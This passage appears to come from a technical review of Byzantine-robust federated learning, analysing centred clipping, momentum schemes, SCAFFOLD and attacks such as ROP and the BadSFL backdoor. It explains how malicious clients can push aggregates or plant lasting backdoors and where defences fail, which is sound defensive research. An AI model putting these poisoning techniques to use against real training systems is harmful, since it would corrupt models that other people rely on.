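Each aggregate becomes the next reference, so part of the error the attacker introduces carries over. How much error can accumulate depends on how strongly the honest clients' updates correct the aggregate.

In the million-coordinate example, suppose that five of the 25 clients are Byzantine, τ = 1, and the honest mean stays fixed. The attackers push the aggregate away from the honest mean by 5/25 × 1 = 0.2 per round. The honest clients pull it back, but clipping shortens their differences too, from about 10 to 1. When the aggregate is 1 unit off, their combined pull is only about 0.08. The push and pull balance when the aggregate is about 2.6 from the honest mean, 13 times the attackers' push in a single round.

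A smaller radius doesn't reduce this error. With τ = 0.1, the attackers' push and the honest clients' pull are both ten times weaker, so the aggregate reaches the same point more slowly. Reducing the honest clients' noise works better. With momentum at β = 0.9, their distance from the mean falls from 10 to 2.3, and the balance point is at about 0.6. Once honest updates fit inside the radius, increasing τ lets the attackers push harder without helping the honest clients.

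Momentum has a drawback here too, because at high β the old aggregate changes slowly, so a push at right angles to it keeps nearly the same direction each round and accumulates in the model's weights. Özfatura and colleagues measured a related effect for ALIE. The average cosine between its shifts in consecutive rounds was 0.94 without momentum and 0.999 at β = 0.99. When they reversed the sign of ALIE's shift every other round, training with the trimmed mean converged normally.

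### What the attack did in tests

The main tests used 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, and one clipping pass per round. The table shows the model's accuracy with τ = 1, averaged over five runs. The last column shows accuracy under the ALIE attack for comparison.

| Dataset | Clients' data | ROP, β = 0 | ROP, β = 0.9 | ROP, β = 0.99 | ALIE, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Similar | 70.6% | 79.3% | 83.8% | 90.7% |
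| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 6.4% | 10.7% | 19.2% | 59.0% |
| MNIST | Differing | 78.8% | 95.4% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Differing | 68.0% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Differing | 19.6% | 23.6% | 26.4% | 60.8% |

Özfatura and colleagues report a loss of nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 with similar data for β = 0.99, the setting the designers of centred clipping recommend. They report 40% for CIFAR-100 and about 7% for Fashion-MNIST with similar data. Momentum reduced the damage on every dataset but nearly eliminated it only on MNIST.

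Özfatura and colleagues also ran the sideways push around the current honest mean, on CIFAR-10 with similar data and β = 0.9. Accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 46.2% when the push started from the old aggregate (ROP) and 86.3% under IPM, which did little harm at this setting. Moving the attack to the reference therefore accounts for 17 of the 40 points between IPM and ROP. The rest probably comes from pushing in a steady direction, which also explains why ROP worked against rules that don't use an old aggregate. With the trimmed mean, ROP reduced accuracy to 65.9% at β = 0.99, still much better than the 48.9% with centred clipping.

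The threat model gives the attackers everything except the server's aggregation rule, including the data needed to predict honest gradients. ROP needs little of this knowledge. On CIFAR-10, when clients held similar data, a variant that used only the old aggregate reduced accuracy to 40.1% at β = 0.9 and 57.0% at β = 0.99, compared with 46.2% and 49.3% for the standard attack in the same set of runs. Any client that receives the models and knows the learning rate could therefore mount an attack of similar strength.

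Five attackers among 25 clients is twice the share that the original guarantee covers. With a single attacker, τ = 1 and no momentum, ROP still reduced accuracy to 60.4%, while IPM left it at 85.8%. With momentum at β = 0.9, ROP reduced accuracy only to 85.4% with one attacker, 80.0% with two and 71.6% with three. Client momentum with centred clipping therefore still offers useful protection when very few clients are malicious.

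### No radius suits every case

Karimireddy and colleagues found accuracy very stable at radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000. That can't hold in general because, as *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) points out, a very large radius turns the rule into the plain average, and a radius near zero returns the old aggregate. The same paper notes that the server cannot compute the radius in the original guarantee, because that radius depends on the variance of the honest updates, and proposes a rule that adjusts the radius over several iterations.

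When clients' data differed, τ = 0.1 failed even without an attacker. On MNIST at β = 0.99, the model was less accurate than with other rules, and on CIFAR-10, training with client momentum failed to converge. Özfatura and colleagues say this contradicts the claim of stability. But the original test used similar data across clients and no momentum, so the new result mainly shows that the original test was narrow.

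They suggest that a small radius and the factor 1−β together make the server learn too slowly. Another likely cause is that a very small radius makes nearly every client move the aggregate by the same distance, τ/n. The aggregate then drifts towards the geometric median of the updates instead of their mean, and clients with unusual data lose influence.

On similar data, the smaller radius sometimes gave higher accuracy. Under ROP on CIFAR-10 at β = 0.99, accuracy was 64.8% with τ = 0.1 and 48.9% with τ = 1. Without momentum, it was 20.3% with τ = 0.1 and 22.8% with τ = 1. This fits the calculation above, in which a wide radius helps attackers only once honest updates fit inside it. Comparing values of β at a fixed τ therefore mixes two effects, since momentum reduces the noise and makes the same radius relatively wider. Karimireddy and colleagues avoided this by scaling τ with 1−β.

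### Sequential clipping with a changing reference

The server can't simply drop the reference point. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) shows that a rule can't be robust if it processes each update separately without side information such as a reference point. Sequential centred clipping (S-CC), a method from Özfatura and colleagues, keeps the reference but makes it harder to predict.

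The server ranks clients by the cosine between their momentum and the old aggregate, then splits the ranking into clusters (three in the tests). It forms buckets by drawing one client at random from each cluster, which gives nine buckets for 25 clients. The server averages the first bucket and pulls this average to within τ of the old aggregate. The result becomes the reference for the second bucket, and the process repeats through all nine. An attacker doesn't know which bucket its update will land in, so it can't tell which reference will apply.

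The ranking is meant to separate colluding attackers. If five of them send nearly the same vector, their cosines are nearly equal and they usually fall into one cluster, so each bucket gets at most one of them. The two honest clients in an attacker's bucket then dilute the attack before the server clips anything.

On CIFAR-10, S-CC improved accuracy under all the attacks tested, both when clients had similar data and when their data differed. At β = 0.9, the setting that Özfatura and colleagues recommend, its accuracy was close to that of training without an attack. A variant with double clipping fully stopped ROP at every β, but did no better than ordinary centred clipping against the other attacks.

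S-CC is weaker against ALIE, as Özfatura and colleagues acknowledge. ALIE's updates stay near the current honest mean, so their cosines with the old aggregate can vary as much as those of honest clients. The attackers may then spread over several clusters and end up in the same bucket. Client momentum makes this less likely by bringing the honest mean closer to the old aggregate, so Özfatura and colleagues advise against using S-CC without momentum.

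S-CC also hides its reference point less well than its design suggests. The first bucket still uses the old aggregate, and after k buckets the reference has moved by at most kτ, so the attacker's guess remains fairly good when τ is small. With a large τ, the final aggregate could be the average of the last three clients or fewer, because the algorithm as written replaces the reference completely with any bucket average that lies within τ of it, which erases the contribution of earlier buckets.

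Özfatura and colleagues conclude that S-CC offers "complete robustness against ROP". That claim seems too strong, because they designed ROP for a fixed reference and describe no attack adapted to S-CC. No independent test of S-CC seems to have appeared.

### Later tests of centred clipping

Ordinary centred clipping has done fairly well in independent tests. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) compared three methods under four attacks on handwritten characters, and centred clipping had the highest final accuracy. All clients had similar data, which is the easier case. *DP-BREM* (2023) combined centred clipping with client momentum and privacy noise. Without attackers, it was almost as accurate as private training with a plain average, so clipping need not reduce accuracy much with suitable settings.

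Otsuka and colleagues got a worse result with a related method that clips changes in momentum instead of distances from an old aggregate. With 20 honest clients and no attackers, it had the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared. They attribute this to the bias that clipping introduces unless the operator chooses the limit very carefully.

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, try to reduce this bias. Under centred clipping, an update far outside the radius still shifts the aggregate by τ/n, the maximum for a single update. Under a truncated-quadratic loss, the penalty stops growing beyond a certain distance, so updates farther away have no effect. In the seven-number example, the two tens would have no effect. Wang and colleagues report better robustness than competing rules on MNIST,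 Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the change affects updates outside the limit, and ROP is designed to stay inside it.

*Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (2024), by the four researchers who designed ROP and two new co-authors, combines a slow, steady push with larger changes to a few sensitive weights. The paper reports that this attack was effective against eight defences, including centred clipping. The attack was about as strong when the attackers had only their own data, which again suggests that they don't need to see honest updates.

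## What can the server still detect when it sends its momentum to the clients?

An attacker can work out the server's momentum from two successive models, but honest clients normally ignore it. Some training methods send the momentum to every client, and each client mixes it into its own steps. Honest updates then share a large component that comes from all clients' earlier updates, including attackers'. If the server compares these updates directly, they look far more alike than the clients' data alone would make them.

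### Where optimizer state can live

The simplest arrangement keeps all optimizer state on the server. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles et al., 2020) calls its version FedOpt. Clients run plain SGD, and the server averages their weight changes and passes the result to an optimizer such as Adam as if it were a gradient. Clients receive only the model, so FedOpt sends the same amount of data as FedAvg. An old update can affect a client's next one only through the change it made to the model.

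*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar arrangement to train language models on computing clusters with slow connections between them. Each cluster takes about 500 steps with AdamW, a variant of Adam, before it reports its weight change. An outer optimizer then applies Nesterov momentum, a form of momentum that gives the newest gradient extra weight, to the average change. With eight workers, DiLoCo did as well as fully synchronous training while communicating 500 times less. Douillard and colleagues describe the method as robust to differing data and to clusters that drop out, but it uses a plain average and has no defence against Byzantine workers.

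*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) notes that in typical implementations, each DiLoCo worker stores a copy of the outer momentum. The workers' local steps don't use this copy, so it affects their updates no more than momentum on a central server would. The paper also tests a version in which each worker keeps a momentum of its own weight changes, and shows that averaging these gives exactly the same model. As with client momentum, the models would differ if the server used a rule such as the median instead of the average.

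Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FedCM*, make the server broadcast its momentum M along with the model. At every local step, the client moves along

(1−β)gᵢ + βM

instead of its own gradient gᵢ. (Xu, Wang and colleagues write α for 1−β.) The client uploads its total weight change as usual, and the server divides it by the learning rate and the number of steps. The average of the results is the next M, without any separate momentum calculation.

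FedCM is meant to stop clients from drifting towards the optimum for their own data during local training. If M is close to the gradient of the average loss, the extra term cancels much of the difference between a client's gradient and everyone else's. Clients don't need to store anything between rounds, which suits phones that take part once. The extra traffic goes only from server to client, which is the faster direction. At the average mobile speeds that Xu, Wang and colleagues cite, a vector of ten million parameters (40 MB) takes about 7 seconds to download and 25 seconds to upload.

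*Mime* (Karimireddy, Jaggi and colleagues, 2020) also broadcasts the server's state but builds it differently. Clients hold the state fixed during their local steps, then upload their new local model and a gradient computed on all their data at the model the server sent out. The server averages the local models to get the next model and uses only the gradients to update its state. Karimireddy and colleagues chose this design because the state can be much more sensitive to a biased gradient than the model step is. A Byzantine client sends a biased gradient deliberately, so the server has to screen both uploads.

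A simpler variant, MimeLite, stops there. In the full version of Mime, the server also sends c, the clients' average gradient at the server's current model. At each local step, a client takes the gradient at its local model, subtracts its own gradient at the server's model, and adds c. At the first step the two gradients cancel, so all honest clients take the same step. If clients take only one local step, a server that screened only the returned models would catch every deviation but would have no protection against a false c. *Mime* lists Byzantine defences among the "orthogonal directions" that one can combine with the method, which seems too optimistic for rules that screen updates by length or angle.

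Byrd-NAFL, from *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), applies momentum only on the server, to the output of a robust aggregation rule. In other methods, clients upload their own state, such as control variates or Adam's second moments.

| Where the state lives | Examples | Server sends | Client sends | What shapes the next honest update |
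|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server only | FedOpt, DiLoCo's outer momentum, Byrd-NAFL | Model | Weight change or gradient | Model and own data |
| Client only | Client momentum | Model | Momentum | Model, own data and own past gradients |
| Broadcast | FedCM | Model and momentum | Weight change | Model, own data and everyone's past updates |
| Broadcast, with separate gradients | Mime, MimeLite | Model and state; in Mime also c | Local model and full gradient | Model, own data and everyone's past gradients |
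| Uploaded | Control variates, second moments | Model and combined state | Weight change and own state | Model, own data and everyone's past state |

### Why honest and hostile updates look alike

The calculations that follow are not published results. They apply FedCM's formula to a client that takes one local step. Its normalised update is then

uᵢ = (1−β)gᵢ + βM.

The momentum term βM is the same for every client, so the difference between two clients' updates is (1−β)(gᵢ − gⱼ). At β = 0.9, the updates are one tenth as far apart as the gradients.

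The angles between updates change even more. Suppose gᵢ, gⱼ and M all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each update has squared length 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, and the dot product of the two updates is 0.9² = 0.81. The cosine between the updates is therefore 0.81/0.82 = 0.988, although the cosine between the gradients is 0. If client i reverses its gradient, the cosine between its honest update and the reversed one is (0.81 − 0.01)/0.82 = 0.976.

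| β | Length of M | Cosine between two honest clients | Cosine between an honest update and its reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.976 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

The last row is often more realistic because M may be much shorter than a single client's gradient. M averages many clients over many rounds, which cancels most of the noise. The cosine similarity is then weaker, but it is still clearly positive for an update made with a reversed gradient.

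FLTrust weights clients by the angle between their update and one the server computes from its own data. It would fail badly here if the server included M in its own update. A client whose gradient is at right angles to the server's would get a trust score of 0.988, and one whose gradient is exactly opposite would get 0.976. Limits on update length also become weaker, because with the unit vectors above, a client whose gradient is ten times too long sends an update only 1.5 times as long as normal. A length limit of 1 would even accept an update of −M, which corresponds to a gradient of −19M.

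### Subtracting the momentum again

The server knows M and β, so it can undo the mixing:

gᵢ = (uᵢ − βM)/(1−β).

With one local step, this restores the gradients exactly. The cosine between the two honest clients' gradients returns to 0, and the reversed gradient has a cosine of −1 with the honest one. The server can then apply any test it would use on ordinary gradients. The attackers gain no new options, because every update they might send corresponds to exactly one gradient.

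Many rules don't even need the subtraction. Krum, Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, Bulyan, DnC and an exactly computed geometric median all depend only on how the updates lie relative to one another. If every update shrinks by the same factor and shifts by the same vector, so does the output. Writing R for such a rule,

R(u₁, …, uₙ) = βM + (1−β) · R(g₁, …, gₙ).

The right-hand side is what the server would compute if it didn't share the momentum and clients sent plain gradients. With one local step and any of these rules, broadcast momentum therefore produces the same models as server-only momentum, even though the clients appear to agree more.

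The subtraction is less useful when clients take several local steps, because it gives a client's average gradient over the path it took, and the server never sees the points on that path. Suppose a model has one weight, M = 1, β = 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.01. Two honest clients both have a gradient of 1 at the model the server sent, but the first client's loss has curvature 2 and the second's has curvature 10. After ten steps, the subtraction gives 0.91 for the first client and 0.56 for the second. With M = −1, it gives 1.07 and 1.35. The server can't correct for this without knowing each client's curvature.

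Plain FedAvg clients also compute gradients at points the server doesn't see, but their paths depend on their own data. At β = 0.9, most of a FedCM client's movement can come from M, so attackers who have shifted M also influence where honest clients compute their gradients. One advantage is that when M = −1 moved both clients uphill, their gradients grew in response. However, the gradient of the client with the steeper loss moved further from the true gradient of 1, which widened the gap between the two clients, and a robust rule might then exclude that client.

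The server also needs to know how many steps each client took. If one client takes 300 steps and another takes 30, the first client's raw weight change contains ten times as much of M. Subtracting 30 steps' worth of momentum from it would leave 270 steps' worth. FedCM avoids this by giving every client the same number of steps. If the number varies, the server has to either trust the clients' reports or set each client's number itself.

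### How an error returns in honest updates

Subtraction shows what a client added in the current round, but it can't show whether M was wrong to begin with. Suppose the honest clients' mean gradient ḡ stays constant, batch noise is independent between clients and rounds, and the attackers shift the aggregate by the same vector b every round. With one local step,

M ← βM + (1−β)ḡ + b.

Without attackers, the momentum M would settle at ḡ. With attackers, each round multiplies the existing error E in M by β and adds a new error b, so E grows toward b/(1−β). That limit is 10 times the single-round error b at β = 0.9 and 100 times at β = 0.99.

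In the earlier example with seven numbers, the honest gradients run from 0.7 to 1.4 with a mean of 1.02, and the two attackers act as if their gradients were 0.6. If M starts at the correct value, 1.02, and β = 0.9, the honest updates in the first round run from 0.988 to 1.058, the attackers send 0.978, and the median is 1.008. The median's error of 0.012 is easy to overlook, but M falls to 0.942 after ten rounds and eventually to 0.90, an error of 0.12. By then, honest clients that still follow the protocol send updates that average 0.912 instead of 1.02.

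Honest clients all repeat the same part of the error, βE, so comparing clients can't reveal it. Comparing M with the restored gradients doesn't help either if the server uses the same rule, because the median of those gradients is 0.90, the value M has reached. The server would need other evidence, such as a gradient computed from its own trusted data without the momentum.

The total error depends on the aggregation rule. If the rule's error is at most √κ times the honest spread, then b is at most √κ(1−β)σ, because broadcasting M shrinks the spread to (1−β)σ. Dividing by 1−β bounds the total error by √κ·σ. Server-only momentum has the same limit, because each aggregate can be off by up to √κ·σ and the running average of a constant error equals that error.

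A fixed clipping radius behaves differently. Suppose the server uses centred clipping around M, with radius τ, and honest updates fit inside the radius. The attackers can push by δτ in every round. The honest clients pull M back towards ḡ, but only by (1−δ)(1−β) times the current error, because they send βM back to the server along with their gradients. The push and pull balance at

δτ / ((1−δ)(1−β)).

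With 20% attackers and τ = 1, the error is 2.5 at β = 0.9 and 25 at β = 0.99. With client momentum, honest clients pull back by (1−δ) times the error, so the same radius gives an error of 0.25. An operator who adds broadcast momentum to a system with centred clipping therefore has to multiply the radius by 1−β or apply the original radius to the restored gradients.

Even with a suitable radius or a rule such as the median, broadcast momentum lacks the main advantage of client momentum, which averages out noise while leaving a steady gradient at full size. Broadcast momentum shrinks the noise and the client's current gradient by the same factor. The table assumes β = 0.9 and honest gradients with a spread of 1.

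| Momentum | Spread the rule sees, noise only | Limit on lasting error, noise only | Spread the rule sees, heterogeneity only | Limit on lasting error, heterogeneity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server only | 1 | √κ | 1 | √κ |
| Broadcast | 0.1 | √κ | 0.1 | √κ |
| Client | 0.23 | 0.23√κ | 1 | √κ |

If the attackers start behaving honestly, the error in M shrinks by a factor of β per round. It falls below 1% of its original value after 44 rounds at β = 0.9, or 459 at β = 0.99. At β = 0.9, the remaining error moves the model as far as nine more rounds of the full error would. Banning the attackers doesn't speed up this decay, because the error is already in M. With client momentum, the attackers' past contributions are stored in their own momentum vectors, so a ban removes them at once. A server that broadcasts M could reset it to zero after a ban, but would lose the useful history it contains.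 Neither the ban nor the reset reverses the displacement of the model's weights.

Real gradients change as the model moves. If the attack continues, training can settle at a point where the honest gradient cancels the push, so that M is zero and the honest clients' mean gradient has length ‖b‖/(1−β). The total is the same as before, but the momentum now looks harmless and the damage is in the model. The decay times above apply to an attack that stops before the model has settled.

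### A shared anchor on the server

Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, report that a similar mixture improves robustness. Clients in their method, ByzULDP, send client momentum mᵢ. Before aggregation, the server replaces each one by

Mᵢ = βR̃ + (1−β)mᵢ,

where R̃ is the previous aggregate with privacy noise added. The honest clients never use R̃ in their own steps, so this is server-side mixing rather than broadcast momentum. Its main purpose is privacy. It reduces the effect that any one client can have on the aggregate by a factor of 1−β, so the server can add less noise.

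Xiang and colleagues call βR̃ a "shared anchor" and tested it separately without privacy noise. They simulated 1,000 clients, 250 of them Byzantine, and each client had images from two classes. The table shows MNIST accuracy without and with the anchor, at β = 0.85. In the mimic attack, all Byzantine clients copy one honest client.

| Attack | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median |
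|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 80.7 → 83.3% | 89.8 → 88.4% | 67.1 → 86.0% | 38.9 → 21.6% |
| Reversed mean | 67.5 → 87.1% | 80.7 → 89.4% | 77.4 → 89.0% | 68.9 → 84.8% |
| Mimic | 70.1 → 85.9% | 87.5 → 90.0% | 40.5 → 79.2% | 19.3 → 59.6% |
| IPM | 73.6 → 89.2% | 88.4 → 90.2% | 86.2 → 90.0% | 68.9 → 87.1% |

Across MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, accuracy rose in 28 of 32 comparisons. All four drops occurred under the ALIE attack, with either centred clipping or the coordinate-wise median. Centred clipping lost at most about two points, but the median lost 17 points on MNIST.

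The gains may come from the server averaging the rule's outputs over many rounds, which smooths out large swings from one round to the next. Those swings can be considerable when each client holds only two classes. This is a more likely reason than the one Xiang and colleagues give, which is that the anchor draws the clients' updates together and so makes the robust rule more effective. Their explanation can't hold for the trimmed mean or the coordinate-wise median, because adding the same vector to every update and shrinking them all equally doesn't change which values these rules keep. The same is true of the geometric median if the server computes it exactly.

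That explanation also fits most of the ALIE results, because averaging over rounds doesn't remove a steady push. The geometric median's gain of 19 points on MNIST is an exception, though its gain on Fashion-MNIST was only two points.

The experiment also provides little evidence on whether the anchor would help a server that already uses strong client momentum. Xiang and colleagues set the weight of past gradients in the clients' momentum to 0.1, which by their formula lowers the noise's standard deviation by only about 10%.

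Xiang and colleagues also don't make clear whether the server mixes the malicious vectors, which they define relative to the already mixed updates Mᵢ. If it doesn't, and the honest mean matches the anchor, the reversed-mean attack is equivalent to a raw message of about −12 times the honest one. Some of the gain could then come from making the attack cruder. Their method also uses one local step per round, and they leave several steps to future work.

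### Byrd-NAFL and momentum after aggregation

Byrd-NAFL is a cleaner test of server-only momentum, because its clients send ordinary gradients and store nothing. The server applies a robust rule to get R, then updates

z ← βz + R and w ← w − η(βz + R).

There is no factor 1−β, so in the long run a steady gradient moves the model by η/(1−β) times its length per round.

Xu, Fan and colleagues assume that the aggregate satisfies the angle condition used in Krum's original guarantee and that its expected squared length is at most c₁ times the squared gradient plus c₂. With ρ = 1 − sin α for the condition's angle α, D for how far the loss starts above its minimum and L for the smoothness constant, they prove for small enough η that

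average of ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ 2(1−β)D/(ρηT) + Lφc₂η/((1−β)ρ), where φ = (2β² − β + 1)/(1−β).

The theorem covers 0 ≤ β < 1. Compared with plain SGD at the same learning rate η, β = 0.9 cuts the first term to a tenth but multiplies the second by 172. If momentum uses a lower η so that the second terms match, its first term is 17 times larger than plain SGD's. The theorem therefore shows that momentum after aggregation can be safe, but not that it speeds up training. Xu, Fan and colleagues also show that their bound is tighter than the one for ordinary momentum, but at β = 0.9 the second term is only about 9% smaller.

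Heterogeneity makes some lasting error unavoidable, yet the second term appears to vanish as η shrinks. This apparent conflict arises because the angle condition can fail near a minimum, where the honest gradient becomes shorter than the rule's error. A relaxed version of the theorem covers that case and adds a term that doesn't vanish, 2κ(V + G²), where V is the variance of the batch noise and G measures heterogeneity. Noise remains in this term because the rule aggregates fresh gradients instead of client momentum.

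On MNIST, Byrd-NAFL learned about as fast as C-RSA, a robust method that compresses gradients, and much faster than the other methods tested. With 30 or 40% of the 500 clients Byzantine and Krum as the aggregation rule, each client in Byrd-NAFL exchanged 19 to 24 MB with the server before the model reached 80% of its peak accuracy. C-RSA and a method that communicates less often needed 14 to 19 MB, though C-RSA missed the target in one of the eight settings. Robust SGD without momentum needed 75 to 80 MB, and ordinary server momentum needed 89 to 94 MB.

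Xu, Fan and colleagues used the same η and β for both momentum methods on MNIST, and their own analysis shows that this makes the methods' long-run step sizes almost equal. The fourfold difference in speed is hard to explain unless the ordinary momentum included the factor 1−β, which would have made its steps 20 times shorter. Much of Byrd-NAFL's lead over ordinary momentum may therefore come from larger steps.

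On CIFAR-10 with similar data across clients, client momentum was more resilient than SGD or ordinary server momentum, though Byrd-NAFL was more accurate than all three. When the clients' data differed, the server methods generally did better. With 20% Byzantine clients, Byrd-NAFL beat the next-best method by 14 points under the mimic attack and by 5 points when attackers reversed the honest mean. With 30%, the margins were 10 points and 1 point.

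Xu, Fan and colleagues attribute the weakness of client momentum to momentum vectors drifting apart when clients' data differ. The way Krum selects clients could also explain it. Client momentum vectors change slowly, so Krum may select the same client for many rounds, and the model then trains mainly on that client's data. When clients send fresh gradients instead, noise makes the selection vary, and the server's momentum averages over the clients Krum picks.

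A large β could also harm training. On MNIST, β = 0.95 worked best, β = 0.99 made accuracy oscillate when attackers reversed the honest mean, and β = 0.999 reduced accuracy to chance even without an attack. Xu, Fan and colleagues kept η fixed in this test, so raising β also made the steps much larger. On a sentiment-analysis task, gradually lowering β during training reduced late oscillations and mostly improved accuracy under attack.

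The main comparisons used fairly crude attacks, such as sending the honest mean multiplied by −10. An additional MNIST test used four attacks designed to evade robust rules. Byrd-NAFL with Krum collapsed under ALIE, and under IPM its accuracy stayed at chance for about 700 steps before recovering to roughly 85%. With the trimmed mean or Bulyan, Byrd-NAFL collapsed under both of these attacks. Only the version with centred clipping reached high accuracy under all four. Xu, Fan and colleagues conclude that the method inherits the weaknesses of its aggregation rule, as the calculation for a steady push would predict.

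## What happens when clients also upload optimizer state?

FedCM's clients receive the server's momentum but send back only a model update. Other methods also have each client upload part of its optimizer state, and the server combines these state vectors and sends the result to every client. If the server applies its robust rule only to the model updates, a Byzantine client can upload a false state vector that goes unchecked into the combined state every honest client receives.

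### SCAFFOLD's two uploads

To keep clients from drifting apart during local training, as FedCM also does, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, use control variates, which are stored estimates of gradients. Client i keeps a variate cᵢ that estimates its own gradient, and the server keeps c, an estimate of the average gradient over all clients. At each local step the client changes its model yᵢ by

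yᵢ ← yᵢ − η(gᵢ(yᵢ) − cᵢ + c),

where η is the local learning rate. Subtracting cᵢ takes out what is peculiar to the client's data, and adding c puts in the direction that all clients share. If both estimates are good, the client moves roughly along the average gradient, which it couldn't compute alone. If all the variates are zero, the method is FedAvg.

After K local steps the client computes a new variate cᵢ⁺. Under Option I, this is the client's gradient at the global model x, which takes an extra pass over the data. Option II reuses the local steps:

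cᵢ⁺ = cᵢ − c + (x − yᵢ)/(Kη).

The client then uploads two vectors, the model change yᵢ − x and the variate change cᵢ⁺ − cᵢ. The server averages the model changes as usual. It also sums the variate changes, divides by the total number of clients n, and adds the result to c. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the method converges no matter how much the clients' data differ, but their proof assumes that every client is honest.

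### What a false variate does to honest clients

The worked examples from here on apply published formulas to simple cases and are not themselves published results. Let uᵢ = (x − yᵢ)/(Kη) be a client's model update, rescaled to the size of a gradient, and let ḡᵢ be its average gradient over the local steps. An honest client sends

uᵢ = ḡᵢ − cᵢ + c,

and Option II sets its new variate to exactly ḡᵢ.

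Suppose the five honest clients in the seven-number example have steady gradients of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and their variates have settled at the same values. The two Byzantine clients have followed the protocol so far, so c is 1.02. Each honest client's gradient and variate cancel, so all five send c, which is 1.02. The Byzantine clients also send 1.02 as their model update, but each reports a variate change of −7. The server's c falls by 14/7 = 2, to −0.98. In the next round all five honest clients send −0.98, so Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all return −0.98, and the model moves in the wrong direction.

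The example also shows that SCAFFOLD moves the clients' heterogeneity from the model updates into the control variates. The honest gradients have a spread of 0.23, but the model updates have none, so a bound such as κσ² on the model updates is zero. This does not avoid the error floor in earlier guarantees, because a server that aggregates the variates robustly still has to deal with the same spread of 0.23.

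A false variate also lasts longer than an error in broadcast momentum, which shrinks by a factor of β each round after the attack stops. The server's c is the sum of all the changes that clients have reported, divided by n. An honest client's changes add up to its latest variate, but a Byzantine client can make its changes add up to anything, and that total stays in c after the client leaves or the server bans it. The server can subtract the total only if it has recorded it.

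### Recomputing the variate on the server

Under Option II, the server can close this channel by ignoring the second upload and calculating the variate change itself. The change equals (x − yᵢ)/(Kη) − c, and the server already has x, yᵢ and c. In the example, a model update of 1.02 implies a variate change of 0, so a reported change of −7 is false. If clients skip the second upload, they also send half as much data.

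To recompute the variate, the server has to know the client's number of gradient steps K and learning rate η. In *Federated brain tumor segmentation* (2024), a benchmark of federated methods on medical images, each institution divides its weight change by its own number of gradient steps, so a false step count would distort the recomputed variate. The server also needs exact weights. With K = 10 and η = 0.01, rounding each weight by up to e changes the recomputed variate by up to 10e.

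Under Option I, the server cannot recompute the variate, because the client calculates it separately from its own data. *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity* (2026) analyses a version in which each client computes 2K stochastic gradients per round, K for its local steps and K for its next variate. The server could still check that the new variate is close to ḡᵢ, which it can work out from the model update and the client's earlier variates. But the two estimates use different random examples. If the noise in a single gradient has a standard deviation of 1 and K is 10, they typically differ by about 0.45 even before the model's movement adds to the gap, so the check can miss a false variate that differs from ḡᵢ by a similar amount.

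If the server recomputes each client's control variate from its model update, a client can no longer send a variate that contradicts the update. This doesn't help against a poisoned update with a matching variate, which a client can produce by training correctly on flipped labels.

A small bias can also build up through the recomputed variates. Suppose the two Byzantine clients always send a model update 0.1 below the honest clients' update, a gap that ordinary batch noise would hide. The median still equals the honest value. But the server computes a variate change of −0.1 for each Byzantine client, so c falls by 0.2/7 ≈ 0.03 per round. If the honest gradients stay the same, c changes sign after 36 rounds, and so do the honest updates.

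The server can limit this by applying its robust rule to each client's total instead of its latest change. After 36 rounds, the two Byzantine totals are −2.58, far outside the honest range of 0.7 to 1.4, and the median of all seven totals is 0.9. The attackers do no better by holding their totals at 0.6, which also gives a median of 0.9. This reduces the problem to aggregating seven gradients, with the same limits. As with DeMoA, the server must store one vector per client.

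Clients can also compute their corrections without a second upload. In *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025), each client updates its control variate locally after the server has aggregated the models. If every client participates, each can add the difference between the aggregate and its own update to its correction c − cᵢ. If the server uses a robust aggregate instead of the mean, attackers can influence the corrections only through that aggregate. Errors in the aggregate still carry over to the next round, because each honest client's next update equals the previous aggregate plus the change in its own gradient.

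### BadSFL: a lasting backdoor, but an untested explanation

*Mind the Cost of Scaffold!* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) argues that SCAFFOLD can make honest clients help a backdoor attack. The paper's attack, BadSFL, uses the broadcast variate c to predict how the global model will change and trains a backdoor meant to survive those changes. The attacker also generates synthetic images of classes it lacks, so that its model stays accurate on ordinary inputs.

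The experiments used 20 clients, half chosen at random in each round. The attacker joined at round 10 and left after round 40. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the model still gave the attacker's chosen label on more than 90% of backdoored inputs when training ended at round 100. Under two earlier attacks, that figure fell below 50% after round 60. The model's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 60%, so these results come from a fairly weak classifier.

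Han and colleagues also tested four defences (differential privacy, pruning, FLAME and SparseFed, which makes updates sparse) and report that the backdoor remained highly effective under all of them. None of these tests applied a robust rule to the variates, so they don't show whether one would have helped.

The evidence that honest clients helped is also indirect. BadSFL differs from the earlier attacks in its synthetic data, its forecast and its treatment of the variate, and no experiment separates these effects. A direct test would pair the poisoned model with an honest client's variate, then measure how much honest updates change. Removing the attacker's total from c at round 40 would show whether the false variate makes the backdoor last. It could, since such totals don't fade, but a backdoor trained to withstand later updates might last as long without it.

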